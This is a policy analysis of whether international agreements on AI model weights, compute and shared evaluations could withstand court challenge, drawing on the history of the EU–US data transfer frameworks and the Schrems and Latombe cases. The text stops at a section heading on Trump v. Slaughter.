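# Can international agreements on securing AI model weights and computing power survive legal challenge?

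## What is being agreed, and how can a court undo it?

International agreements on AI security are commitments between governments, sometimes joined by companies, about who may hold the weights of advanced AI models, use the chips that train and run those models, or test the models. The broadest term for them is "arrangement", which covers any commitment that crosses a border, from a treaty to a pair of national rules that two governments write to match. Most of these arrangements are too new to have a record in court.

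Personal data law is the best guide to how courts might treat these agreements. Since 2000 the European Union and the United States have set up three frameworks that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, chiefly over US surveillance. Their successor, the Data Privacy Framework of 2023, survived a first challenge in September 2025 before the General Court, the EU court one level down, and the challenger has appealed. AI agreements are fairly similar, because they too involve a government letting something valuable leave its territory on the basis of another government's promises, which a judge may later find too weak.

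### Weights, compute and shared evaluations

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Producing them takes enormous computing power, large amounts of data and years of research. RAND (2024), the US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights skips all of that and needs only the model's architecture (its structure before training) and enough computing power to run it. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments in which a model processes text). These prices are old, but running a stolen model still costs much less than making one. A thief also escapes the restrictions and monitoring that the developer imposes on ordinary users,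 and nobody can recall the copy.

Weights are also unusually easy to write a rule about. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress. A company can keep weights on a few secured servers, whereas know-how spreads through code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories. A rule on weights therefore covers something definite, at least until the developer publishes the model. After that, as RAND points out, guarding particular copies has no value.

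The closest thing to an existing arrangement on model weights is the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026. Combs (2026) reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* that the ten signatories are the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. According to InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian account of Financial Times reporting, they undertook to strengthen the protection of AI-related technologies whose illicit acquisition or transfer could give other states a military or intelligence advantage. That description fits model weights, but also chip designs and much else.

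Compute means the advanced chips, and the data centres that house them, on which companies train and run AI models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count its use as large-scale when it involves thousands of AI chips for several months, a level at which governments could oversee the leading developers and leave smaller users alone. Customs officers can stop shipments of chips, but a customer can also rent the use of chips over a network from a data centre in a third country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), which runs export controls on civilian goods with military uses, gave this remote access as its reason for a new chip rule in November 2026.

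The current arrangement on compute is the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the founding text of the US-led initiative that also produced the San Francisco Declaration. Its signatories call a reliable supply chain indispensable to their economic security, and the initiative covers chips and the minerals and energy that AI requires. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* counted 24 governments in the initiative.

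Shared evaluation is the testing of AI models by bodies from more than one country, or the exchange of results between them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024, does this now. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network's ten members met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers matters such as choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full abilities, and making different evaluators' results comparable. The Institute also reported that Network participants have carried out three joint testing exercises, the latest on AI agents. None of this requires sharing model weights, but testers do need access to a model, so a government can block foreign testers by restricting that access.

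### The legal forms

A treaty binds states under international law, and a US president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to make one. An executive agreement also binds states, but the president can conclude it without that vote, under a statute or the president's own constitutional powers. A memorandum of understanding records what the parties intend to do, usually in wording chosen to avoid creating a legal obligation. A government can also sign a contract with a company, for instance to let government testers examine a model before release. Or several governments can adopt coordinated rules without signing an agreement.

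| Form | Who can end it | Which court can hear a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Any party, on the treaty's withdrawal terms; US presidents have in practice withdrawn without a Senate vote | An international court, if the parties have accepted one; national and EU courts can review their own side's acts |
| Executive agreement | The US president or the partner government, usually by giving notice | US courts, if the agreement or a measure under it harms someone entitled to sue; the partner's courts for its own side |
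| Memorandum of understanding | Either side, at any time | Usually none, though a court can review a national measure that carries it out |
| Contract with a company | Either party, on the contract's terms | The court or arbitrator that the contract or national law designates |
| Matching national rules | Each government, for its own rule | Each country's courts, for that country's rule only |

The declarations of 2026 most resemble the memorandum. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text of another, which nine states and nine companies signed on 9 November. Companies cannot be parties to a treaty between states, which suggests that the declaration is not one. Signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Elsewhere the wording is vague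 and leaves a judge very little to apply. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and on incident reporting the signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A court can hardly annul a text with no legal effect, but signatories can also abandon it without legal consequences.

Each of the EU–US data frameworks, though often described as an international agreement, rested in law on an adequacy decision by the European Commission, the EU's executive. In such a decision, the Commission finds that a foreign country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. The Commission adopts the decision alone, and the other country does not sign it or take on any treaty obligation by it.

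The United States contributed a set of promises under its own law to the 2023 framework. *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) describes the main one, an executive order from President Biden that limits signals intelligence to what is necessary and proportionate and provides for a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. American companies also certify that they follow a set of privacy principles. Each side can remove its half of the framework without the other's consent. An EU court can annul the Commission's decision but has no power over the executive order. If a US president revokes the order, the Commission's decision remains in force, describing protections that no longer exist, until the Commission or an EU court acts.

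US export controls are one-sided too. They require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. BIS writes its rules under a US statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and allied governments have no vote on them. Within days of the San Francisco Declaration, which Singapore signed, BIS brought into force new licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore and four other countries, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Singapore could protest, or comment on the rule as any company could, but no agreement with the United States required BIS to get its consent first.

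### How a case reaches a court

Judicial review is a court's power to decide whether a government act is lawful and to set it aside if it is not. Judges do not rule on whether the policy is wise, and they can hear a case only if someone with standing, a legally recognised stake in the matter, brings one. In US federal courts, a claimant must show a concrete injury that the government's act caused and that a ruling could repair. A private person who challenges an EU act directly must normally show that it affects them directly, and for many acts also that it singles them out in some way. If the challenge succeeds, the court annuls the act, which means declaring it void, in EU law ordinarily as though it had never existed.

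The latest data case involved all three ideas. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the General Court to annul the adequacy decision behind the Data Privacy Framework. His standing was doubtful, but the court rejected his arguments without settling that point. Nash explains that because Latombe sought annulment, the judges could consider only the situation in July 2023, when the Commission adopted its decision, and not later events in Washington. On appeal, the Court of Justice may still find that Latombe had no right to sue.

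A European with a complaint can also take a slower route, going first to a national data protection authority and then to a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice whether the Commission's decision is valid. Nash expects the next serious challenge to come this way and to cover later events.

Standing could be a higher barrier to challenging AI arrangements than it has been for data transfers. Almost any European who uses an American online service can complain about where their data goes. A control on weights or chips mostly affects a small number of developers, chip makers and their customers, so they have the clearest right to sue. But many of these firms depend on the same government for licences and contracts, and perhaps have the most to lose by suing it.

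### Four ways an arrangement ends

Legal challenge is one of four dangers an arrangement has to survive. A court can annul it, a government can withdraw it, a change in domestic law can remove a part it relied on, or it can stay on paper while nobody enforces it.

Annulment is the most public of these endings, and it can be abrupt. If a court annulled the Data Privacy Framework, companies would immediately need substitutes such as standard contractual clauses, which are data protection terms that the Commission has approved in advance. But annulment can also lead to renegotiation. The EU and the United States replaced both frameworks that the Court of Justice struck down, each time with stronger American promises.

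A government can withdraw without going to court, and often very quickly. The US Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*) and lifted the restrictions before the end of the month (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). For a foreign government that had planned around those models, it made little difference whether the order would have stood up in court.

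A change in domestic law is harder to notice because the arrangement itself stays the same. When the General Court upheld the Data Privacy Framework, it gave weight to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US body that oversees intelligence agencies. Early in 2025 President Trump had dismissed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum and, in Nash's view, probably unable to open new investigations. The text of the Commission's decision had not changed. AI arrangements also depend on domestic bodies. A shared evaluation, for example, relies on each country's testing institute, and a government can close its institute or give it other work without leaving any agreement.

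The only US export classification written specifically for model weights was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 as a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and certain weights. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The weight classification stayed in the regulations for about eighteen more months, until BIS formally removed it in November 2026. Morrison Foerster describes the time between as a period of uncertainty over which parts of the rule were still valid.

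An unenforced promise can be much harder to detect between states. Baker and colleagues argue that governments may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can check that others are doing the same. They set out six largely independent methods of checking, from security features inside the chips to interviews with staff. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could begin with relatively little preparation, though it is unclear how well they would work. States could probably evade the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress, and many of the devices do not yet exist.

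## Why did the first two EU–US data transfer frameworks fall?

Under both Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, American companies promised to protect Europeans' data, but US intelligence agencies could still obtain it, and Europeans had no effective way to challenge those agencies in court. The EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 because the European Commission had approved it without making any finding on this problem. When the Commission approved Privacy Shield, it did examine the problem but wrongly concluded that US law protected the data adequately, so the court struck down that framework too, in 2020. Lawyers call the judgments Schrems I and Schrems II, after Maximillian Schrems, the Austrian privacy campaigner whose complaint led to both.

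### How Safe Harbor worked

A 1995 EU directive prohibited companies from sending personal data to a country outside the Union unless that country ensured an adequate level of protection. On 26 July 2000 the European Commission decided that protection in the United States was adequate if the company receiving the data followed privacy principles that the US Department of Commerce had issued five days earlier.

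Joining the scheme took little effort, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015) shows. A corporate officer sent the department a letter describing the company's privacy policy and what it did with European data, and the company could receive data under the scheme from that day. If it later broke its promises, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, could pursue it for deceptive business practices. By September 2013 the list had 3,246 companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple.

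A wide exception let companies depart from the principles as far as national security, the public interest or law enforcement required. Under an annex, companies had to obey US law where it imposed a conflicting obligation.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed how much data the agency was collecting from American internet companies. The Commission investigated and published two papers that November. It found that every company involved in PRISM, one of the programmes Snowden had revealed, appeared to belong to Safe Harbor, and that the scheme had therefore become a channel for US agencies to reach European data. It also found that a significant number of member companies were not fully following the principles. The Commission concluded that Safe Harbor could not continue unchanged, but that revoking it would hurt the companies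 that used it, so it kept the scheme and opened talks with the US government. Two years later the court used both papers as evidence against the Commission's decision approving Safe Harbor.

### From one complaint to an EU-wide ruling

Schrems had used Facebook since 2008. Facebook's European users signed up with its Irish subsidiary, which sent their data to servers in the United States, so the Irish Data Protection Commissioner was the responsible regulator. On 25 June 2013 Schrems asked the commissioner to prohibit those transfers. The commissioner refused to investigate, partly because there was no evidence that the NSA had accessed Schrems's own data, and partly because the European Commission had already decided that US protection was adequate. Schrems challenged the refusal in the Irish High Court, which asked the Court of Justice whether the European Commission's decision prevented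 the regulator from investigating.

The Court of Justice answered that a national regulator cannot overrule an adequacy decision but must still examine complaints about one with complete independence. If the regulator finds a complaint convincing, it must be able to go to a national court, as the complainant can if the regulator rejects it. A judge who shares the doubts must refer the matter to the Court of Justice, because only that court can declare an EU act invalid in such a case. Such a declaration applies to the whole Union, as the Commission's decision did, so the court could not rule for Schrems alone.

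Schrems also did not need to prove that anyone had read his messages. In EU law, a public authority's access to personal data interferes with the right to private life whether or not the person is harmed. US courts require much more, and the Irish High Court later described their standing rules as excessively difficult for Europeans to satisfy.

The timetable below combines dates from the 2015 judgment and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd* (2020).

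| Step | Schrems I | Schrems II |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the Irish regulator | 25 June 2013 | 1 December 2015 (reworded complaint) |
| Irish High Court refers questions | 17 July 2014 | 4 May 2018 |
| Hearing at the Court of Justice | 24 March 2015 | 9 July 2019 |
| Judgment | 6 October 2015 | 16 July 2020 |
| Time from complaint to judgment | 2 years 3 months | 4 years 7 months |

Schrems II took twice as long as Schrems I, largely because of the Irish proceedings. A new data protection commissioner provisionally agreed with Schrems and in May 2016 brought a High Court action, naming Schrems and Facebook as defendants. The High Court heard evidence on US surveillance law, with the US government taking part, and published its findings in October 2017. Facebook fought the referral to the Court of Justice up to Ireland's Supreme Court, which dismissed its appeal on 31 May 2019, according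 to the list of rulings in *SCCs*, by the Data Protection Commission (the present name of the commissioner's office). In Schrems I, by contrast, neither Facebook nor the US government had submitted arguments to the Court of Justice.

Each framework stayed fully in force during the litigation, because EU acts are presumed lawful until they are withdrawn or the court strikes them down. Safe Harbor lasted fifteen years and Privacy Shield four.

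### Schrems I: the missing findings

The court assessed Safe Harbor under the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights. Article 7 protects private life and communications, Article 8 protects personal data, and Article 47 gives anyone whose EU rights are violated the right to an effective remedy before an independent tribunal.

The 1995 directive did not define "adequate" protection, so the court did. A foreign country's law and international commitments must in fact ensure protection essentially equivalent to the EU's, though the methods and level of protection need not be identical. The court reasoned that companies could otherwise escape EU law by processing data abroad. The foreign safeguards must also prove effective in practice. The Commission must check periodically that its finding of adequacy still holds, and judges may consider events after that finding. The court said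 it would review the Commission's assessment strictly because so many people's rights were at stake.

Safe Harbor failed this test at an early stage. Its principles applied only to companies that had signed up, not to US public authorities, and national security took priority over them without limit. The European Commission's decision did not find that US law restricted what US authorities could do with Europeans' data or that Europeans had legal protection against those authorities. The Federal Trade Commission could deal only with commercial disputes.

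The court declared the Commission's decision invalid because the Commission had never found that the United States ensured adequate protection. It did not formally rule that US surveillance law was inadequate, and it did not examine the content of the privacy principles. It also objected to a clause that restricted national regulators' power to suspend transfers, because the Commission had no authority to limit that power.

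The court also made two points relevant to a future dispute about US law itself. It said that a law giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. It also said that a law giving people no way to seek access to their data, or to have it corrected or erased, fails to respect the essence of the right to judicial protection. Any replacement framework would have to deal with both points.

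### Privacy Shield: assurances by letter

The Commission adopted Privacy Shield on 12 July 2016. This time it assessed the limits on US agencies' access to data in 69 numbered paragraphs of its decision. According to Nash, the new framework had more detailed rules for companies and stronger enforcement by US regulators. Privacy Shield kept the earlier framework's exception for national security in nearly the same words.

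The United States made most of its contribution in letters attached to the decision. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence described the limits on surveillance, and the Justice Department did the same for law enforcement. Secretary of State John Kerry promised an ombudsperson to whom Europeans could complain about US surveillance. The main limits on intelligence work came from Presidential Policy Directive 28, which President Obama had issued in January 2014. It required agencies to keep collection "as tailored as feasible" and gave foreigners some protection. The directive was already in force when the court struck down Safe Harbor, so the ombudsperson was the more substantial change.

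### What Section 702 and Executive Order 12333 allowed

The outcome of Schrems II depended on two sources of US surveillance power. One, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, lets the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence jointly authorise surveillance of foreigners outside the United States to obtain foreign intelligence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court must approve the programme each year. It reviews a certification describing the categories of intelligence to be collected, but does not decide whether the agencies have good grounds to target any particular person.

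The Irish High Court described two programmes under Section 702. Under PRISM, internet companies must give the NSA all communications to and from a "selector", an identifier such as an email address. Under UPSTREAM, the telecommunications companies that run the internet's main cables and switches must let the NSA copy and filter the traffic to pick out communications to, from or about a selector.

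Executive Order 12333, a presidential order, governs intelligence work more generally, and surveillance under it does not require any company's help. The High Court found that under the order the NSA could tap undersea cables in the Atlantic and collect data on its way to the United States, before Section 702 applied. No statute governed this activity and no court supervised it.

### Schrems II: disproportionate surveillance and no tribunal

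The court first held that EU data law covered Facebook's commercial transfers, even though security agencies might later use the data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had replaced the 1995 directive in 2018, expressly requires the Commission to consider a foreign country's national security legislation before finding its data protection adequate.

Under the proportionality test in Article 52 of the Charter, a law may limit a right only as far as is necessary for a legitimate aim. The court has long read this to require that the law permitting the interference itself define its limits, with clear and precise rules and minimum safeguards against abuse. As the court understood it, Section 702 set no limits on the power to run foreign intelligence surveillance programmes and gave no guarantees to the foreigners they might target.

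Presidential Policy Directive 28 bound the agencies, but the US government conceded, when the court asked, that the directive gave individuals no rights they could enforce before a judge. Executive Order 12333 gave them none either. The directive also allowed agencies to collect data in bulk where they could not use an identifier to narrow the search, and the court found that nothing defined the scope of this collection clearly enough. It concluded that the United States had not limited its surveillance to what was strictly necessary.

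This reasoning is more convincing for Executive Order 12333 than for Section 702. Under Section 702, PRISM collects the communications of chosen accounts, and when the General Court upheld the Data Privacy Framework in 2025, it accepted that the statute authorises only targeted collection. In 2020, the Court of Justice had instead objected that Section 702 did not define who could be targeted and that no judge checked the choice of targets.

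The ombudsperson lacked sufficient independence and power. The Secretary of State appointed the ombudsperson, who worked within the State Department and reported to the Secretary, and no rule protected the office-holder from dismissal. The US government had promised that the agencies would correct any violation the ombudsperson found, but the court found nothing that let the ombudsperson issue binding orders and no legal safeguard that complainants could rely on. The Commission had acknowledged that other legal remedies did not cover some surveillance, including that conducted under Executive Order 12333. Europeans therefore had no access to anything like the tribunal that Article 47 requires.

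The Privacy Shield decision, on which thousands of companies depended, fell in a lawsuit that originally concerned only the standard contractual clauses Facebook was using. Privacy Shield did not exist when the regulator filed the suit. It became part of the case because Facebook relied on it as proof that US protection was adequate, and because the Irish judge asked whether its ombudsperson met the requirements of Article 47.

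### What companies did after each judgment

Neither judgment gave companies time to adjust. In Schrems II the court considered whether to keep Privacy Shield in effect temporarily to avoid a legal vacuum. It saw no need to, because the GDPR allows transfers without an adequacy decision in certain situations, such as when the person explicitly consents. These exceptions are little help to a social network that continuously sends millions of people's data abroad.

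Most large companies had a better fallback in standard contractual clauses. The European company that sends the data and the foreign company that receives it both sign these terms. The recipient promises to follow EU data protection rules and confirms that it knows of no local law that would prevent this. If the law changes, it must tell the sender, which can suspend the transfers or end the contract. If the recipient cannot comply, it must return or destroy the data. People harmed by a breach can claim compensation.

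The court upheld these clauses in the same judgment that struck down Privacy Shield. A contract between two companies cannot bind the NSA, but the court did not think this made the clauses invalid. The Commission had written them for use with any country and had made no finding about US law in them, and they included a workable way to stop transfers when the recipient could not keep its promises. Companies now had to check the destination country's law case by case, add further safeguards where necessary, and stop the transfers if the safeguards were not enough. If a company did not stop, the national regulator had to make it.

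Companies could no longer rely on the Commission's judgment of US law, and the court had just found that law deficient. Standard contractual clauses had not been struck down and still gave companies a legal basis for transfers, but a regulator could reject that basis at any time. A replacement framework took nine months to arrive after Safe Harbor fell and three years after Privacy Shield fell.

### The fine on Meta

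Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into Facebook's transfers in August 2020, a month after Schrems II. Court proceedings halted the inquiry until May 2021, and the regulator issued a draft decision in July 2022. Facebook's parent company, Meta, was using the European Commission's updated 2021 clauses together with extra safeguards of its own. The regulator's *Inquiry concerning data transfers from the EU/EEA to the US* found that these still did not address the risks identified in Schrems II.

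The regulator proposed suspending the transfers but not fining Meta, because it considered a fine disproportionate. Four of the 47 other European authorities it consulted insisted on a fine. The dispute went to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national regulators together, and the board sided with the four. On 12 May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest penalty under the GDPR at the time (EDPB, *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook*, 2023). It also gave Meta five months to suspend future transfers and six months to stop unlawfully storing European data in the United States.

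Meta said it had acted in good faith and pointed out that the Irish regulator had initially thought a fine unnecessary, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Meta had until 12 October 2023 to suspend its transfers, according to the law firm Matheson in *EU-US Data Transfers Back in the Spotlight Following Record €1.2bn Fine*. But in July, before that deadline, the Commission adopted the Data Privacy Framework, which gave companies a new legal basis for their transfers.

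Meta is still contesting the fine. Newman (2026) reported in *Meta's appeal against record-high GDPR fine unlocked after EU court ruling* that a Court of Justice ruling in February 2026 had cleared the way for Meta's case by confirming that companies can challenge the board's decisions directly in the EU courts. By then, the Irish regulator had collected €17.5 million of the more than €4 billion in fines it had imposed on large technology companies since 2020, according to the newspaper Business Recorder, which attributed the shortfall to lengthy legal challenges.

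Orders to stop transfers can also face setbacks in court. In June 2026 the Irish High Court upheld a €530 million fine on TikTok over transfers to China but told the regulator to reconsider its order suspending them, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*.

### Did the data stop flowing?

It is hard to tell whether the total flow of personal data to the United States fell after either judgment, because companies do not publish how much they send or which legal basis they use. General internet traffic figures do not separate out personal data.

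The record is clearer for Facebook, which told the Irish regulator after Schrems I that a large part of its transfers already relied on standard contractual clauses, so the loss of Safe Harbor had not removed the main legal basis for those transfers. After Schrems II its transfers continued for almost three years, and in 2023 the EDPB called them "systematic, repetitive and continuous" and their volume massive. The judgments brought Facebook legal costs and a very large fine but did not interrupt its transfers.

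Facebook may not be typical, because it could afford years of litigation and a detailed study of US surveillance law. Small European firms with American suppliers had to make the same assessment with far fewer resources, and some may have switched suppliers or given up a service instead. Facebook's case shows only that a determined company could keep its data moving while the legal basis for doing so was in doubt.

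### Repairs without a new statute

In both cases the court was judging US surveillance law, which it had no power to change. Its judgments could affect that law only indirectly, if the lack of a framework caused enough problems for the US government that it offered concessions.

Each time, negotiators addressed the defects the court had named. Safe Harbor had contained no findings on US surveillance and offered no redress against the intelligence agencies, so for Privacy Shield the Commission made detailed findings and the United States created an ombudsperson. When the court found the ombudsperson too weak, the United States set up the Data Protection Review Court, whose decisions bind the agencies. In neither case did the United States amend Section 702 or put the new limits on spying on foreigners into a statute. When Congress changed Section 702 in 2024, it widened the range of companies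 that have to assist with surveillance.

Negotiators probably relied on presidential directives and letters from cabinet secretaries because these can be issued within weeks, whereas a surveillance bill may take years and may never pass. The Commission also needed a replacement quickly because companies were operating without a secure legal basis.

But Privacy Shield fell partly because it relied on executive promises. The court objected that, even while in force, these promises gave Europeans no rights they could enforce before a judge. The promises that made a quick repair possible therefore also made it legally weaker. However, Schrems II did not say that only an act of Congress would be enough, and the General Court has since accepted a presidential order that sets clearer limits and comes with a stronger review body.

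### Does the EU hold the United States to a double standard?

Critics argue that the Court of Justice demands more of American intelligence agencies than EU law demands of European ones. The argument has a solid legal basis. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and the GDPR does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law. A European intelligence service that intercepts communications with its own equipment is therefore bound by its national law and by the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty with its own court, but not by the Charter.

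The Irish High Court asked the Court of Justice whether US law should be judged against EU law or the laws of the member states, and whether those states' actual national security practices should count. The Court of Justice chose the GDPR and the Charter as the standard. It held that the treaty rule on national security concerns only member states and that a foreign country cannot rely on it. It also noted that the GDPR aims for the same high level of protection throughout the Union, and that national laws cannot be used to measure that level.

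A practical argument for that choice is that if national law were the standard, the court would have to choose among 27 systems, and the weakest might set the level of protection for everyone. Europeans can also challenge their own country's surveillance in its courts and then at the European Court of Human Rights, while Schrems II found that they had no comparable remedy in the United States. The same rules apply to other non-EU countries, as TikTok's fine over transfers to China shows.

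The Charter also limits some surveillance by member states. In October 2020, three months after Schrems II, the Court of Justice ruled in *La Quadrature du Net* that the Charter applies when a government orders telecommunications companies to keep customers' data for security purposes. Governments may issue such blanket orders only when they face a serious threat to national security, for a limited time and subject to independent review.

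The charge of a double standard is therefore stronger for Executive Order 12333 than for Section 702, which also works by placing obligations on companies. If a European agency tapped an undersea cable itself, EU law would not apply, yet the court counted the same activity by the NSA as a reason to strike down Privacy Shield.

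## Will the third data transfer framework last?

The Data Privacy Framework may well survive the case now before the Court of Justice, but the next case is a greater threat. Since the Commission approved the framework in July 2023, two of the US bodies it relies on have lost much of their independence from the president, in disputes unrelated to data transfers. The current case concerns US law as it stood before those events, but a new one could take them into account.

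### How the framework is built

Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed on 7 October 2022, lets US intelligence agencies collect data in bulk only when targeted collection could not reasonably meet an approved intelligence priority. Chambers' *EU General Court upholds the EU-US Data Privacy Framework* lists six permitted purposes: protecting against terrorists, spies, cyber attacks, international crime, weapons of mass destruction, and dangers to the personnel of the United States and its allies. The president can update this list in secret.

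The order also gives Europeans a way to complain about surveillance. A civil liberties officer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence examines the complaint first. The Data Protection Review Court can change the officer's decision, and its rulings bind the agencies. Despite its name, the court is part of the Justice Department. The Attorney General set it up by regulation, appoints its judges for fixed terms, and can dismiss them only for a valid reason, taking account of the standards that apply to federal judges. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), a statement from Schrems's campaign group, attributes the use of an order to the US failure to pass legislation.

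The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is older than the framework. Congress created it on the recommendation of the 9/11 Commission. It has five members from both parties, whom the Senate confirms for six-year terms. According to Clifford Chance's *Transatlantic Data Transfers* (2025), the board checks whether the agencies follow the order, advises on the choice of review court judges, and examines whether complaints are handled promptly.

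The commercial side of the framework works much as it did under its predecessors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) still enforces companies' privacy promises. Until June 2026, a statute allowed the president to dismiss FTC commissioners only for misconduct or poor performance.

| Part of the framework | Legal basis | The president's power over it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on surveillance | Executive Order 14086 | Can revoke or rewrite the order at any time |
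| Data Protection Review Court | Attorney General's regulation, under the order | Can revoke the order or have the Attorney General change the regulation |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Statute, though its tasks in the framework come from the order | Has dismissed members; an appeals court is considering whether that was lawful |
| Federal Trade Commission | Statute | Can dismiss commissioners at will since June 2026 |

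### What the General Court decided

Latombe, who also sits on the board of France's data protection authority, sued as a private citizen on 6 September 2023. The General Court refused to suspend the framework while it considered the case. Ireland and the United States joined the case on the Commission's side. The court rejected the challenge in full on 3 September 2025.

Latombe's most important argument concerned the Data Protection Review Court. Article 47 of the Charter entitles people to an independent and impartial tribunal previously established by law, and Latombe said the review court met none of these requirements. A summary from the Court of Justice of the European Union lists three objections to the review court's independence. The review court examines decisions by an officer who works for the Director of National Intelligence. The Attorney General appoints its judges after consulting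 a board that is itself part of the executive branch. The rules protect those judges from day-to-day supervision by the Attorney General, but do not clearly protect them from other kinds of supervision.

The General Court replied that the officer's independence was irrelevant because the review court could overturn the officer's decisions. It considered the oversight board an independent agency even though Congress had placed it within the executive branch. It also pointed to the limits on dismissing judges and to the order's ban on improper influence by the Attorney General or the agencies.

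Latombe's other objection was that Congress had never passed a law establishing the review court. The General Court held that the form of the legal text mattered less than whether it protected the judges from the executive. American safeguards need only be essentially equivalent to European ones, so a regulation could be enough. This is probably the most generous step in the judgment, since the executive can remove the protections it wrote. The General Court noted that the Commission must monitor US law continuously and can suspend, amend or repeal its decision if that law changes. Much therefore depends on whether the Commission would do so.

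In a second plea, Latombe argued that the agencies should need permission from a judge or an independent authority before collecting data in bulk. The General Court read Schrems II as requiring only that a court be able to review the decision afterwards, a condition the review court met. It also considered the order's restrictions on bulk collection clear enough. It set aside two European judgments on surveillance Latombe had cited, *La Quadrature du Net* and *Big Brother Watch*, because they concerned different contexts and stages of surveillance, according to eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*.

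Relying on review afterwards is weak in practice because the review court acts on complaints, and people seldom know that an intelligence agency has collected their data. A judge who must approve a programme in advance can examine it without waiting for a complaint.

The remaining substantive pleas were about companies. The GDPR gives people a right not to face important decisions made solely by a computer, and Latombe objected that US law has no such general rule. The General Court answered that the GDPR still covers many of the companies involved, and that US laws on credit, employment, housing and insurance offer protection where such decisions are most likely. Some cases fall outside both sets of rules, but the court thought them too few to matter.

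Latombe also argued that the framework did not require adequate data security. The framework's security rule applies to companies that create, maintain, use or disclose data, and the court read those words as covering every kind of processing, including consulting the data.

### Judging the law of July 2023

The General Court looked only at the law and facts of 10 July 2023, so, as LexBlog points out, the judges did not consider what the Trump administration had done since then. The oversight board had lacked a quorum for about seven months when they described it as an independent agency.

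Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, criticises this approach. The Court of Justice had previously held that judges should take account of later events, and Allioui finds the General Court generally less demanding than the Court of Justice was in the Schrems cases. But the Schrems cases came through a national court, whereas Latombe asked the General Court directly to annul the decision, which normally requires showing that it was unlawful from the beginning. The two approaches are therefore compatible, although it is odd that the same framework could be lawful in one kind of case and unlawful in another.

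noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers*, its first response to the judgment, called Latombe's challenge "rather narrow" and predicted that a broader review of US law would have a different outcome. Schrems has an obvious interest in saying so, but the frozen date supports the point. The judgment establishes that the Commission was entitled to approve the framework in 2023. It gives little guidance on whether the Commission is entitled to keep it.

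### The appeal

Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. *Case C-703/25 P* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) sets out four grounds of appeal, none of which concerns automated decisions or data security.

Two grounds concern the review court. Latombe maintains that the rules for appointing and dismissing its judges cast doubt on their independence, and that the General Court distorted the evidence on this point. He also argues that the form of the legal text matters, so a tribunal that the executive created by regulation is not established by law.

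The other two grounds concern bulk collection. In the first, Latombe says the General Court misread *Schrems II* when it accepted review after the event, and was wrong to treat *La Quadrature du Net* as irrelevant and to distinguish *Big Brother Watch*. In the second, he challenges the president's power to secretly update the purposes of bulk collection. He relies on *Roman Zakharov v. Russia*, a 2015 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights condemned Russia's system for intercepting telephone calls.

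The ground about the form of the law could have the widest effect. If the Court of Justice decides that only a legislature can create an adequate tribunal, the United States would need an act of Congress, and Congress did not pass such an act after either of the earlier defeats. The ground about prior authorisation would be easier to satisfy, because a president could require prior authorisation by amending the executive order.

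*EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reported on 19 November that Latombe was still waiting for a ruling. By then, the Court of Justice had apparently not announced a hearing date or published an opinion from an Advocate General, a member of the court who often recommends an outcome before the judges decide.

### Trump v. Slaughter

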